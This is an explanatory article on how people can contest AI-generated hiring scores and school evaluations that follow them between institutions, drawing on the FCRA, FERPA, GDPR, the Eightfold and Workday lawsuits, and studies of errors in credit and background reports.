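# Contesting AI-generated evaluations that follow people between employers and schools

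## What these evaluations are and which rights already exist

A machine evaluation is a score, grade, rank, flag or written assessment that software produces about a person. Employers use these evaluations to sort job applicants, and schools use them to mark essays, look for cheating and predict which students will do well. The maker is the organization that produces an evaluation, and the user is the employer or school that relies on it. A university that writes its own marking program is both, but the maker can also be a company the applicant or student has never heard of.

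An AI-generated evaluation, or the data behind it, may follow a person to their next employer or school. Anyone who wants to contest it has to rely mostly on laws written for older kinds of records. In the United States, these are the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 (FCRA) and the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act of 1974 (FERPA). In Europe, the main recourse is data protection law, whose common rules date from the 1990s.

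### An applicant and a student

Erin Kistler, a product manager in Los Angeles with about 19 years' experience, applied for several jobs at the payments company PayPal in December 2025. The application link had the web address of Eightfold AI, a California company that sells recruitment software to more than 100 employers. PayPal did not interview her. In *Kistler v. Eightfold AI Inc*, a class action over whether Eightfold has to obey the FCRA, she and another applicant, Sruti Bhaumik, allege that the software rates candidates from 0 to 5 for likely success and that employers often discard low-ranked candidates before a person looks at their applications. In their account, PayPal is the user of the evaluation and Eightfold is its maker.

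Eightfold describes its score as a match between a candidate and the requirements of a particular job, so a low score at PayPal would not itself appear at Microsoft or Netflix, where Kistler says she has also applied through Eightfold. But the plaintiffs, citing Eightfold's privacy policy, allege that the company keeps an applicant's data, including inferences about attitudes, intelligence and aptitudes, and can use it to evaluate the same person for other jobs. If the plaintiffs are right and one of those inferences is wrong, a second employer could receive a new score based on the same mistake. The complaint does not trace a particular error from one employer to another.

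Suppose detection software flags a community college student's essay as probably machine-written. The instructor accepts the flag, and the college enters a finding of academic dishonesty in the student's file. A year later, the student applies to transfer to a university. According to *Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA)*, a guide from the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American advocacy group, a school may, without the student's consent, send a student's records to another school where the student seeks to enrol. The university's admissions officer sees the finding, but can't tell that it began with a software score unless someone at the college recorded this.

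### Why a mistake does more harm when it travels

An instructor who knows the student's writing can look at the drafts, decide that the software was wrong and drop the matter, but the university has no drafts and has never met the student. Records tend to lose this kind of context when they move, and they did so long before anyone used software to judge essays. Senator William Proxmire of Wisconsin, who introduced the bill that became the FCRA, gave the Senate an example in a speech printed in the Congressional Record (1969). After a severe injury, a man had missed several car loan payments with the lender's permission. The credit bureau's computer recorded only that the payments were late, and banks that didn't know about the arrangement kept refusing him loans.

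Harm also multiplies with the number of users. Proxmire warned that a person could lose all his credit, his insurance and perhaps his job "because of a dispute on a single unjust bill". He did not discuss how repeated rejections affect later judgments. When five employers turn down the same applicant, both the applicant and a sixth employer may reasonably take that as evidence about the applicant. If all five relied on one maker's profile, their rejections together amount to only one piece of evidence.

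There is a stronger case against sharing mistaken records than against sharing records at all. Sharing also passes on good records, and Proxmire accepted that consumers needed an efficient reporting industry to get credit promptly. He also admitted that nobody had definitively studied how accurate the files were. His evidence was mostly letters from people who had been harmed, which showed what kinds of damage could happen but not how common they were.

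### What a person needs in order to contest an evaluation

To contest an evaluation, a person needs to know that it exists, see it, get it changed, and have the change reach everyone who holds it. Each step is useless if an earlier one fails. The congressional debates of 1969 and 1970 illustrate all four.

Reporting companies often deliberately kept people from knowing that they had been reported on. Until shortly before Proxmire spoke, the standard contract of the Retail Credit Company of Atlanta, which investigated people for insurers and employers, forbade its clients to tell anyone that the company had reported on them. An insurer that refused somebody because of a false report of alcoholism could not tell the applicant where the story came from. A lender refused a New York assemblyman for no apparent reason, and he learned only after repeated calls that a credit bureau had confused him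 with someone else. Proxmire doubted that a less persistent person would have found out. Representative Leonor Sullivan of Missouri, who led the work on the bill in the House, wanted every agency to tell each person once that it held an active file on them, but the Senate's negotiators refused. Under the compromise, people learn the agency's name only after somebody rejects them because of its report.

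People may be unable to dispute a file even after an agency tells them something about it. Sullivan described an agency that tells an insurer that a man "uses marihuana" but tells the man only that his file shows "traits of moral laxity", which is too vague for him to answer. She argued, in the debate printed in the Congressional Record (1970), that people should have access to whatever the agency would pass to the employer, insurer or lender. With a machine evaluation, even that access may not be enough, because the employer too may receive little more than a number. An applicant who learns that the number was 2.5 still does not know which fact or inference to dispute.

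Whether a person can get an evaluation changed depends partly on money. Credit bureaus earned their income from lenders and other business customers, so time spent with the people in their files reduced their profits. The manager of an Arkansas bureau wrote in a trade publication that some bureaus discouraged complaints by adding nuisance charges or making people wait two weeks for an interview. The maker of a hiring score is in the same position, since the employer pays and the applicant does not. The kind of statement in dispute also matters. *U.S. moves to curb prying*, a 1971 newspaper report on the new American law, separated "hard data" such as income and payment history, where errors were mostly clerical and easy to fix, from gossip, which was much harder to correct. Scores share a difficulty with gossip, because there may be no plain fact to check them against.

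Once a record has been changed, its copies have to be changed too. A Californian real estate broker told Proxmire that a court had convicted him of a felony in 1962 through mistaken identity. The real criminal confessed in 1963, but at the beginning of 1969 the broker still could not get credit. Similarly, when a community college removes the finding of dishonesty from its own file, that does not remove it from the university's copy.

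### The Fair Credit Reporting Act

The FCRA grew out of worry about secret dossiers. Proxmire told the Senate that Retail Credit held files on 45 million people and sold 35 million reports a year to 40,000 customers. The files covered drinking, adultery, marital quarrels and morals. Much of the information came from neighbours, and a typical investigation took half an hour. When pressed on this at a congressional hearing, the company's general counsel defended hearsay, saying civilised society could not do without it. Computers added to the worry. A few years earlier, the executive branch had proposed a national data bank on every citizen and quickly abandoned it when Congress objected. Proxmire argued that private firms were now building roughly the same thing with none of the public safeguards. One of them, the Credit Data Corporation of California, had 20 million files on computer tape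 and was adding 50,000 a week.

In October 1970 Sullivan told the House that computerised data banks threatened to turn a person into "blips" in an "unthinking machine", and that such a machine could make him lose his good name, a job or insurance without cause. She was describing machines that stored and repeated what people had said, whereas the software in Kistler's complaint also forms the assessment. Her objection still applies to it with little adjustment, because she was troubled that a person could lose his good name without knowing it and for no good reason.

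Congress passed the FCRA that month as one title of a bill about secret foreign bank accounts. Sullivan's subcommittee had twice failed to gather a quorum for its own version, and the House never debated credit reporting as a separate measure. Sullivan thought the Act was weaker than it should have been. She said it would protect people from inaccurate reports but would not adequately protect their privacy. Other members, including Chalmers Wylie of Ohio, objected that most reports were accurate and helped consumers, and that the way the House was legislating left questions unanswered. One question was whether the bulletins that hotel associations circulated about guests who left without paying were consumer reports. The House negotiators stated that they were not, but Proxmire told the Senate that they could be. William Widnall of New Jersey asked, "How does anyone interpret congressional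 intent with this kind of a record?" This dispute over which businesses the Act covers when they pool information about people is close to the dispute over Eightfold.

Despite its title, the Fair Credit Reporting Act covers more than credit. In its opening section, *Congressional findings and statement of purpose*, Congress described a mechanism for investigating people's creditworthiness, character and general reputation. The Act defines a consumer report as information from a consumer reporting agency that bears on a person's creditworthiness, character, general reputation, personal characteristics or mode of living, and that somebody uses, or expects to use, in deciding on credit, insurance, employment or certain other matters. A consumer reporting agency is a business that regularly assembles or evaluates information on people in order to supply such reports to others. Neither definition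 requires a debt, a bank or a loan. The Act does not cover reports on businesses, as Sullivan confirmed on the floor.

A background check on a prospective warehouse worker can be a consumer report under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, and a score may be one too. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency with the main responsibility for the Act, took that position in its circular *Background Dossiers and Algorithmic Scores for Hiring, Promotion, and Other Employment Decisions* (2024). The bureau reasoned that a company could be "assembling or evaluating" information if it collected data on people to train an algorithm that scores workers for employers. The circular stated the bureau's policy in 2024 and created no enforceable rights.

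### The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act

Secret files also led to FERPA, though these files were in schools and parents were the first to demand access. Senator James Buckley of New York proposed the law from the Senate floor in May 1974, as an amendment to an education bill. In his speech, printed in the Congressional Record (1974), he described a junior high school pupil whose principal barred her from her graduation ceremony as a "bad citizen". The school had a file on her poor citizenship and would not let her parents see it. Buckley argued that errors in such files could do devastating harm to the "academic future and job prospects" of a student who knew nothing about them.

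Buckley was also worried about prediction. A Pennsylvania school district had planned to use a questionnaire to identify potential drug abusers among its eighth-grade pupils so that the school could intervene early. Child psychiatrists testified that a labelled child might decide to live up to the label, or that classmates might turn on the child. A federal judge asked how many pupils the questionnaire would wrongly label, and found that the programme violated the families' privacy. The judge's question also applies to software that predicts which students will fail or drop out. Buckley acknowledged drawing on *Records, Computers, and the Rights of Citizens*, a report to the federal health and education department on automated systems of personal data, so computers were part of the background here as well.

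Under FERPA, schools that receive federal funds, as all public schools and many private ones do, must let parents inspect their child's education records and ask the school to correct anything inaccurate or misleading. Schools also generally need consent before disclosing those records to outsiders. These rights pass to the student at 18 or on entering college. An education record is one that relates directly to a student and that the school, or someone acting for it, maintains. The Congressional Research Service (2005) traced the law to parents' belief that they should be able to learn what information schools were using to make decisions about their children. Congress enacted the law without holding hearings and amended it later that year at the urging of colleges, which were worried about confidential letters of recommendation.

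### European data protection law

European law, by contrast, began with the movement of data across a common market. By 1990 several member states had data protection laws and others had none, which threatened to obstruct that movement. The European Commission's *Amended proposal for a Council Directive on the protection of individuals* (1992) aimed to remove the obstacle by ensuring a high level of protection in every member state. The Commission also dropped its earlier formal distinction between rules for public and private bodies. The European Parliament's summary, *Personal data protection* (1992), gives the principle as the same protection whatever the sector. The directive became law in 1995, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) replaced it in 2018. Both give people the right to see their personal data and the right to have inaccurate data corrected, known as the right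 of rectification.

Both also restrict decisions that seriously affect a person and rest solely on automated processing, which neither the FCRA nor FERPA does. The 1995 directive gave performance at work, reliability and conduct as examples of what such processing might assess. European legislators were therefore addressing the judgement itself as well as the accuracy of the data used to make it.

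The FCRA applies to consumer reporting agencies and their customers, FERPA to the records of schools that take federal money, and European law to personal data held by almost anyone. Suppose the invented student graduates and applies for a job, and a screening company obtains the old finding and reports it to the employer. In the United States, FERPA covers the college's copy and the FCRA covers the screening company's report, so the student has separate rights against the college and the company. In Europe, the GDPR would cover all three: the college, the screening company and the employer.

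## How an evaluation is made and how it reaches the next institution

The finding of dishonesty against the student is an ordinary record, and every institution that gets a copy reads much the same words. Erin Kistler's score is harder to follow from one employer to another, because Eightfold's software calculates a new one for each job she applies for. How the software turns a résumé into a score determines what could pass from PayPal to the next employer.

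### How Eightfold produces a Match Score

Eightfold calls the number Match Score. Eightfold's *AI-powered talent matching*, written by an engineer on the company's AI platform team, explains it in three steps. In the first, a language model converts the whole résumé and, separately, the job description into vectors, long lists of numbers that place each text as a point in a space with many dimensions. Texts with similar meanings land near each other, so the software can detect that a machine learning engineer at a financial technology company and a data scientist at an insurer may do similar work, although their titles and industries differ.

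The second step adds features that a recruiter would recognise. The software makes separate vectors for skills, job titles, employers, degrees and schools, and mostly compares them by cosine similarity, which is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Real vectors contain many numbers, but two are enough to show the calculation. If a job's skills are represented as (3, 4) and a candidate's as (4, 3), the similarity is (12 + 12) / (5 × 5), or 0.96. For a candidate at (4, −3), it would be 0.

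Eightfold calculates skill overlap twice, once with all the skills a candidate has listed and once with only those from recent jobs. Somebody returning to programming after five years away would score lower on the second measure, even with every required skill on their résumé. The software also compares the candidate's current title with the title of the open job and predicts the candidate's next title. It makes this prediction with a recurrent neural network, a model that processes a sequence one item at a time, in this case the person's past titles, skills and time in each job. In the engineer's example, someone who has gone from support engineer to quality assurance engineer to backend engineer will probably be a senior backend engineer next.

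A similar network predicts the person's next employer. Eightfold calls this feature "hireability" and uses it to estimate whether the person would join a company like the one that is hiring. The engineer describes it as a core feature, although applicants have already shown their interest by applying. Recruiters can also name a few successful employees as ideal candidates, and the software measures how closely the applicant resembles them and the hiring manager.

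In the third step, a model combines hundreds of features into one prediction. Eightfold trained this model on tens of millions of past candidate-job pairs, using data on who applied, who advanced, who got the job and who did well in it. Eightfold then scales the prediction to between 0 and 5 and rounds it to a half point, so only eleven scores are possible. If it rounds to the nearest half, the recruiter sees a 3 for a candidate at 3.24 and a 3.5 for one at 3.26.

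According to the engineer, the scaling gives the highest ranks to candidates who are likely to "engage and succeed at securing the job". That is largely a prediction of what recruiters will do, and only partly of how well the person would work. If recruiters used to overlook people who changed industries, a model fitted to their decisions may give such people low scores, and its predictions could still be correct. The post leaves out the weights and the conversion formula, so an applicant could not recalculate the score from a résumé.

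Eightfold does this on a very large scale. Its *Responsible AI* reports an outside audit of more than 29 million candidate assessments from 2024 and 2025, counting only those for which candidates had declared their demographic details.

### What the company documents and what it denies

Kulp (2026) reported in *Job seekers are suing an AI hiring tool used by Microsoft* that both sides in Kistler's lawsuit accept that Eightfold uses AI to produce the score. Eightfold (2025) lists the inputs in a notice about New York City's law on hiring software. The employer supplies the job description and any skills, experience or education it wants. The candidate supplies work history, education and skills, and LinkedIn may supply more if the employer has connected its LinkedIn recruiting account. Recruiters see the score with a short breakdown of how relevant the candidate's skills, work and titles are.

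The parties disagree about where else the data comes from. The plaintiffs allege in the *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act* that Eightfold gathered Kistler's social media profiles, location data, device activity and cookies. They allege this "upon information and belief", meaning that they believe it but do not know it first-hand. Eightfold's spokesperson told Kulp that the tool uses data that candidates share intentionally or customers provide, and added, "We do not scrape social media and the like."

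Eightfold's *Privacy policy* (2024) falls somewhere between these accounts. The company says that it collects candidates' professional information from LinkedIn, Stack Overflow and GitHub when customers instruct it to, and that it may also get such information from commercial data suppliers. A profile could therefore contain facts that the applicant never submitted to the employer. The company does not describe putting location or browsing data into a Match Score.

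The policy also weakens one of the plaintiffs' claims. In the December 2024 version, the passage they cite about inferences covers information that Eightfold handles for its own purposes, and the examples concern "job positions at Eightfold". Read that way, the passage applies to people who want to work for Eightfold, but Kistler was applying to PayPal. The plaintiffs sued about a year later and may have relied on a newer version.

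Eightfold says in its policy that it may use public sources to keep candidates' job profiles up to date, and it lists this under data that it controls itself. The customer's contract sets how long Eightfold keeps data that it processes on that customer's behalf. Eightfold's *Data Processing Addendum* defines a customer's data partly as whatever enters the system under that customer's account. Neither document settles whether a profile that someone created when applying to one employer can be used for another.

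The dispute over whether employers discard low-ranked candidates unseen may be partly about what counts as rejection. Eightfold says in *AI you can trust* that its AI "does not reject an applicant", and points out elsewhere that recruiters can hire anyone they choose. Both accounts could be true, because a recruiter who receives 500 applications and opens only the top 30 has rejected the other 470 unseen, even though the software only ranked them.

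Eightfold says a Match Score is not "a universal or portable score", and the plaintiffs quote a similar statement without contesting it. The score depends on the candidate's profile, the job and the model. When Kistler applies to Microsoft after PayPal, the job changes, but the profile and the model may stay the same.

### Four routes to the next institution

Some makers keep a file on a person and sell it to every user that asks, as the Retail Credit Company did. A mistake in the file reaches every buyer, but only one file needs correcting. The plaintiffs want the court to treat Eightfold as this kind of business. According to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026), Eightfold calls itself a software company whose customers use its product internally.

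A person can also take one language test, coding test or recorded interview and share the score with several employers or universities, either directly or through the test provider. The person knows that the result exists and can often choose who sees it. A signed digital credential, a certificate whose origin a computer can check, would let them share the result without the provider's help. They have less control if the provider keeps the result and refuses a retake. Pymetrics, a company that assesses job applicants with online games, for example, stored the data from each applicant's games, reused them when the applicant applied for another job it screened, and allowed the games only once every 330 days. For almost eleven months, someone who played badly because of a fever would have been judged on the same data by every pymetrics client they applied to.

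When a school sends its records to the next school, the software's output goes with them only if someone has recorded it as a mark, a finding or a label. How visible it remains depends on the kind of record. Suppose a marking program scores an essay 10 points too low out of 100, and the essay counts for a fifth of the course. The course mark drops by 2 points, and an average over 40 equally weighted courses drops by 0.05. The harm is small, but nobody at the next school could trace it. A finding of dishonesty does far more damage, but the next school can see it and ask about it.

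Finally, employers can each score a person using the same model or the same stored profile, without sending anything to one another. If PayPal lists a skill that its job does not require, the mistake is in J and affects only that job. If the software has misread the dates of Kistler's last job, the mistake is in P and affects every score that draws on the same profile. If the model undervalues careers like hers, the mistake is in M and affects her wherever an employer uses that model. Persuading PayPal to disregard a score would not correct P or M. Even if the software built a separate profile for each employer, it would probably misread the same résumé in the same way each time.

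### Separate accounts at Workday

Workday, a large American maker of human resources software, has described its storage arrangements to a court in a discrimination suit brought by Derek Mobley. Mobley alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs through employers that used Workday's screening features and that all of them rejected him. One of the tools in the case, Candidate Skills Match, compares the skills in a job posting with those in a résumé and reports the match to the employer as strong, good, fair or low.

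Mobley and the other plaintiffs asked the court to order Workday to hand over its customers' applicant data. In May 2026 Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused because the plaintiffs had not shown that Workday controlled the data (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*). Workday's standard contract gives the customer "all right, title and interest" in its content, according to the law firm CDF Labor Law (2026). The district judge then asked whether Workday possessed the data anyway, since it was stored on Workday's servers. In July the court decided that it did not (Strydom, 2026, *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer's Own Settings*). Each customer's data is in a separate, password-protected account, and Workday's contracts don't allow it to open these accounts freely.

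Under that arrangement, Workday could not readily show a second employer what the first had on file. Its candidate-grading software, HiredScore, seems to have the same limit. Workday's *HiredScore AI for Recruiting* advertises finding past candidates again within an employer's "existing talent pools". HiredScore says it assesses only what a candidate submits when applying for that employer's job.

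The court was deciding which documents Workday had to produce. Storing employers' data separately does not prevent the same model from assessing Mobley at every employer. His rejections could have come from a shared model, from criteria that each employer set or from stronger competition, and we cannot tell which from how Workday stores data. Eightfold also defines customers' data by account, so the two companies' arrangements are not completely different. But a court has examined Workday's arrangements, while Eightfold's denial that scores are portable rests on its own documents, which also describe data that the company itself controls.

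There is very little public evidence of finished scores passing from one employer to another. The Kistler complaint does not describe such a case, and the rulings on Workday suggest that it did not happen there. In the closest documented example, pymetrics used the data from a person's games for several employers, but each employer's model normally produced its own score. Evidence is scarce partly because outsiders seldom see more than one employer's results. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), which uses the pymetrics data, describes its dataset as the first to show real algorithmic results for the same applicant at several employers.

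### When many employers use one model

Employers that use the same model can all reject the same person without exchanging any records. Suppose a good applicant applies to five employers, each of which wrongly rejects 20% of good applicants. If the employers' errors are independent, the chance that all five reject this applicant is 0.2⁵, or 0.032%. If all five use one model with the same cut-off for the same kind of job, they make the same errors, and the chance is 20%.

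| Among 10,000 good applicants | Independent errors | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong rejections in total | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| People whom no employer wrongly rejects | 3,277 | 8,000 |
| People whom all five wrongly reject | 3 | 2,000 |

The total number of mistakes is the same in both columns. With a shared model, more people escape error altogether, but all five employers wrongly reject the rest. An audit of one employer at a time would find a 20% error rate in either case. Even if only three of the five employers share a model and the other two err independently, all five wrongly reject 0.8% of good applicants, 25 times the rate if all five erred independently.

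Bommasani and colleagues looked for this pattern in about 4.2 million applications that 3.4 million people made to 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees in the role from those of random people in its database. The model gave every applicant a score between 0 and 1, and the researchers counted anything under 0.5 as a rejection. On average, pymetrics did not recommend 41.8% of applications. The researchers reasoned that nobody was likely to read these applications, since each position received about 2,400.

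The researchers found 42 models that more than one company used, linking 142 pairs of employers. An applicant to two jobs that shared a model would get the same score for both. Few people were in that position, so the researchers focused on the more common case of different models from the same maker. Among people who applied for four positions, 10% got no recommendation, as did 4% of those who applied for ten. As a rough comparison, if every position had rejected 41.8% of its applicants independently, about 3% of people would have failed at all four and about 0.02% at all ten. In a more careful comparison using each position's actual rejection rate, the researchers found that repeated rejection was more common than independent decisions would produce, for every number of applications.

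Part of this excess would appear even if no two employers shared any software, because some applicants are weaker than others and competent recruiters working separately would tend to reject the same ones. The researchers did not measure whether the games predict success at work, so the 4% includes people the models judged correctly as well as people they misjudged. It is therefore not comparable to the 20% in the worked example.

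The researchers tried to address this with an earlier experiment, in which Kline and colleagues sent about 83,000 invented résumés to vacancies at 108 large American companies. Those companies probably used a mixture of methods and suppliers, and they repeatedly rejected the same applicants about as often as expected if their decisions were independent. But Kline and colleagues had designed the résumés to be about equally attractive to employers, and decisions would be expected to look independent when applicants barely differ. The comparison therefore gives only limited support to the view that the shared supplier caused the excess repeated rejections at pymetrics.

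A simulation by the same team gives firmer evidence about the models. At the team's request, pymetrics ran a random sample of applicants through 495 of its models and obtained results for 939 people. Each of them got recommendations from at least 52 models. But no applicant can apply everywhere. When the researchers limited people to the kinds of job that similar applicants had sought, it took 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected every time below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent. Even then, a recommendation only puts an application in front of a recruiter.

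*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) questions how much harm follows when firms share a ranking. In its example, firms hire in turn from one ranking, each taking the best candidate left. The first firm rejects the fourth-ranked candidate, but the fourth firm hires that person because the top three already have jobs. With a fixed number of jobs and candidates, a shared model changes which people end up without work, but not how many, compared with each firm ranking candidates for itself.

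The argument affects the worked example, which assumes a fixed cut-off. Suppose instead that five firms with one vacancy each hire in turn from one ranking of ten candidates. If the model wrongly ranks the second-best candidate fourth, that person still gets a job. If it ranks them seventh, all five firms pass over them, whereas if each firm had used a separate ranking, at least one would probably have placed them near the top. Somebody else fills the vacancy, so employment figures would not show the mistake. The candidate would be ranked too low again in the next round of hiring unless the profile or the model had changed.

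## How often credit and background reports are wrong

Credit and background reports passed between lenders and employers long before software scored job applicants, and researchers have checked some of them against the people they describe. The results show how many mistakes remain in shared files even though the law has let people see and dispute them for decades.

### The Federal Trade Commission's study

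In 2003 Congress told the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), an American consumer protection agency, to find out how accurate credit reports were. The agency delivered its main results in December 2012. The FTC's *Report to Congress Under Section 319* (2015) describes the method again and covers a follow-up with some of the original participants.

Two pilot studies had shown that people with low credit scores were both less likely to take part and more likely to have errors in their reports, so an ordinary random mailing would have understated the error rate. The three national agencies, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, supplied a random list of 174,680 people. The researchers sent proportionally more invitations to those with below-average scores and offered them $75 instead of $25. The 1,001 people who joined resembled the population with credit files in score, age, sex and region. But only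 about 4% of those invited accepted, and people who already suspected a mistake may have been more likely to do so.

Trained associates reviewed 2,968 reports by phone with the participants. When a participant thought an entry was wrong, the associate checked whether the alleged error was material, the FTC's term for errors in information that affects a FICO score, the credit score most American lenders use. The associate then drafted a dispute letter, which the participant signed and mailed to the agency. The letter did not reveal that the sender was in a study. At least eight weeks later, the associates obtained the reports again. If the agency had changed the entry, the FTC treated the error as confirmed, and FICO recalculated the score.

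| Result | People | Share of the 1,001 |
|---|---|---|
| Disputed at least one possible material error | 262 | 26% |
| Had at least one report changed | 206 | 21% |
| Had a different score afterwards | 129 | 13% |
| Moved to a better risk tier | 52 | 5% |

Lenders group borrowers into risk tiers and charge the riskier ones more, so the 52 people in the last row might have paid too much for a car loan. Scores rose for 120 of the 129 people whose scores changed, and fell for the other nine. Most changes were small. According to the FTC's announcement of the results, about one participant in 20 had a change of more than 25 points, and one in 250 had a change of more than 100.

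Whether an agency changes a disputed entry is imperfect evidence of whether the entry was wrong. Turner, Varghese and colleagues (2013), in *Comparing FTC and PERC Studies*, point out that some furnishers, the lenders and others that supply the information, change any entry a consumer disputes, whatever their own records show. Others trust their records over the consumer's bank statements. The first practice makes reports look less accurate than they are, and the second makes them look more accurate. Nobody knows which is more common.

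The agencies had changed nothing for 56 of the people who complained, and had made only some of the requested changes for another 109. For the follow-up about a year later, the associates interviewed 121 people who still had an unchanged item. Of these, 37 accepted that the report had been right, and 84 still believed that something in it was wrong. The 26% who alleged an error therefore probably include some false alarms, while the 21% with a confirmed change leave out some real errors. Both figures also leave out any mistake that the participant did not notice or did not want to correct, such as a late payment that the lender forgot to report.

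Most confirmed corrections lasted. The associates obtained new reports for 202 of the 206 people whose reports had changed, and a deleted entry had come back for two people.

### Newer checks of credit reports

The FTC's participants reviewed their reports in early 2011. More recent figures come from *Credit Checkup* (2024) by Consumer Reports, an American nonprofit that tests products and campaigns for consumers. In February 2024, volunteers checked their own credit reports and answered a questionnaire. Of the 4,308 people who responded, about a quarter could not get a report. Among the roughly 3,250 who could, 44% found at least one error. 34% found a mistake in personal details, such as a misspelled name or an old address, and 27% found one in the information about their debts.

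Nobody checked these answers, and the volunteers were not a representative sample of Americans. Many came through WorkMoney, a nonprofit that texted its members, and almost 35% of respondents had household incomes below $20,000. The 27% who found errors about debts is close to the 26% who alleged material errors in the FTC study, and both figures count errors that people reported before anyone investigated. The samples are so different that the match may be a coincidence.

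The apparent rise in errors from 2021 to 2024 is no more reliable. Ejaz (2021), testifying to Congress for Consumer Reports, said that 34% of nearly 6,000 volunteers had found an error that year and 11% had found one in their account information. Reports may have worsened by 2024, or the campaign may have reached people whose files had more problems.

In October 2023 Consumer Reports surveyed a sounder sample, 2,087 adults chosen to represent the country, and got a much lower number. Of those who had ever checked their credit report, 11% said they had spotted an error. They were answering from memory, and some may have glanced at a report years earlier, while the 2024 volunteers had a fresh report and instructions on what to look for. Neither group went through the FTC's further steps of disputing each item and obtaining the report again, so neither result can replace the FTC's confirmed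 figures.

### Criminal records in background checks

For *The Problem with Criminal Records* (*Criminology*, 2024), Sarah Lageson of Rutgers University and Robert Stewart of the University of Maryland tested criminal background checks on 101 people in New Jersey. They collected three documents on each person: the official state record, which the police tie to a person by fingerprints; a report from a consumer reporting agency, which has to follow the FCRA; and a report from a people-search website, which operates outside the Act. They also interviewed the participants about what the documents contained.

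Lageson and Stewart counted a false positive when a private report listed a charge missing from the state record, and a false negative when it left out a charge that the state had recorded. The percentages of people in the table come from their study, and the counts of charges come from Accurso's *Systemic Failures in Background Check Reporting Is Ruining Lives*, a journalist's account of it.

| | Regulated agency | People-search site |
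|---|---|---|
| People with at least one false positive | 60% | 50% |
| People with at least one false negative | 90% | 92% |
| Official charges missing, out of 1,323 | 672 | 1,065 |
| Charges listed that the state had no record of | 472 | 715 |

The regulated agency found 651 of the 1,323 official charges, so an employer who bought its report would have missed about half. It also listed 472 charges that did not match the state's record, about 42% of what it reported, and hundreds of these seemed to belong to other people. On the website, 73.5% of the listed charges did not match.

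We cannot use these figures to estimate how often background checks wrongly flag people with clean records, because every participant had at least one past charge. To measure that rate, which is the false positive rate in the usual sense, the researchers would have needed people with no charges. The rate for such people could be far below 60%. Legal aid organisations had also referred the participants to the researchers, and people who go to legal aid may have unusually troublesome records.

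The state records used for comparison can also be incomplete. *Technical Advances in Background Checking and the Impact on Work Opportunities*, Lageson's earlier report on 98 New Jersey residents, describes a man whose state record lacked two tickets from 2009, for drinking and smoking in public, because the police had not fingerprinted him for them. A private check that listed such tickets would be correct but would not match the state record, so some of the 472 extra charges may be real.

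Others plainly are not. According to Accurso, one man's official record showed two drug charges, from 1986 and 1991. The regulated agency's report listed 78 more charges, including convictions for armed robbery, burglary and arson. If all 78 are among the 472, he accounts for about a sixth of them, so the percentage of people affected is a better guide here than the number of charges.

### How the errors get in

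The FTC could not tell whether the lender or the agency had caused an error, because its researchers saw only what a consumer would see. But in more than 80% of disputes about debts in collection, the participant said the debt belonged to someone else, which offers some clue to the cause.

A mixed file, which combines information about two people, can arise because no single number reliably connects a person to their records. About 30,000 furnishers send information to the national agencies, and the FTC explains that Social Security numbers are often missing or mistyped. An agency may therefore accept a record with the wrong number if the name, address and birth date fit well enough. Requiring a perfect match would leave some of a person's real history out of their file, but matching too loosely adds a stranger's debts to it.

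Background check companies have less identifying information, since they often match court records by name, alias and date of birth. Suppose 500 people in a state share a name. A company that searches by name alone could attach any one of them to the records of the other 499. Adding the date of birth removes most of the confusion, but if the 500 were born evenly over 60 years, about 11 would still share a full date of birth with someone else on the list. Accurso reports a warning from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau that name-only matching produces more false matches among Hispanic, Black and Asian people, whose surnames are less varied.

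One of Lageson and Stewart's participants lost a job because a background check wrongly reported that he had assaulted a police officer in another state. The man who had been convicted shared his name, his birthday and three of the last four digits of his Social Security number. Another participant had once used an alias similar to one used by a man with a long criminal record. Stewart told *Maryland Today* that the other man's record followed the participant for decades ("Study Shows Background Checks Don't Always Check Out").

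Duplicate entries in a background report may lead an employer to mistake an applicant with one offence for a repeat offender. In 2013, FTC official Maneesha Mithal told a Senate subcommittee about the agency's case against HireRight, an employment screening company that had since settled. The FTC alleged that HireRight listed the same offence several times in one report and also included other people's records.

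Missing outcomes do similar harm, because an arrest with no result looks like an open case. The error is often in the official record, which private companies then copy. Of the 98 people in Lageson's earlier report, 15 had at least one entry in their state record with the outcome unavailable, and 13 had an arrest marked as waiting for court, in many cases more than ten years after it happened. One man's record showed a burglary arrest from 1981 as still pending in 2017. He did not remember the arrest, and neither the local police nor the county court had a record of it. Better matching methods would have prevented the false assault conviction, but they would not help him, because the state's own file already listed the arrest under his name.

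### When the file is right and the score is wrong

From 17 March to 6 April 2022, Equifax sent lenders wrong credit scores because of a fault in the code on an old server that it was about to replace. In a statement published by the property news outlet Inman (2022), Equifax said the fault might have led to the miscalculation of "certain attributes used in model calculations". An attribute is a figure that software works out from a person's file, such as their number of accounts, and the scoring model combines many of them. Equifax (2022) later confirmed that the information in consumers' credit reports did not change during this period.

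Someone a lender turned down that April could have read every line of their credit report and found nothing to dispute. The FTC's method would also have missed the fault, because it began with a consumer noticing a wrong entry. FICO's recalculation might have revealed a discrepancy, but only if someone had compared it with the score the lender received.

Estimates of the damage depend on what people counted. KSL NewsRadio's *Equifax issued wrong credit scores for millions of consumers* reported that Freddie Mac, a government-backed company that buys mortgages, had told its clients that about 12% of all the scores Equifax released in those three weeks might have been incorrect. Equifax said that fewer than 300,000 people had seen their scores move by 25 points or more, and that only a small number might have received a different credit decision. These figures could all be true, because they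 count scores, people and decisions, and a score that is two points out is still incorrect. But the claim about credit decisions comes from Equifax's own initial analysis, and the company had good reason to prefer a low number. Borrowers sued, saying that lenders had refused them or charged them more. *FCRA Class Action Survives Equifax's Motion To Dismiss* (Maatman, Riley and McCormack, 2023) reports that Equifax argued in that case that the FCRA's accuracy rule did not apply to scores at all.

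### Errors per report, per person and per decision

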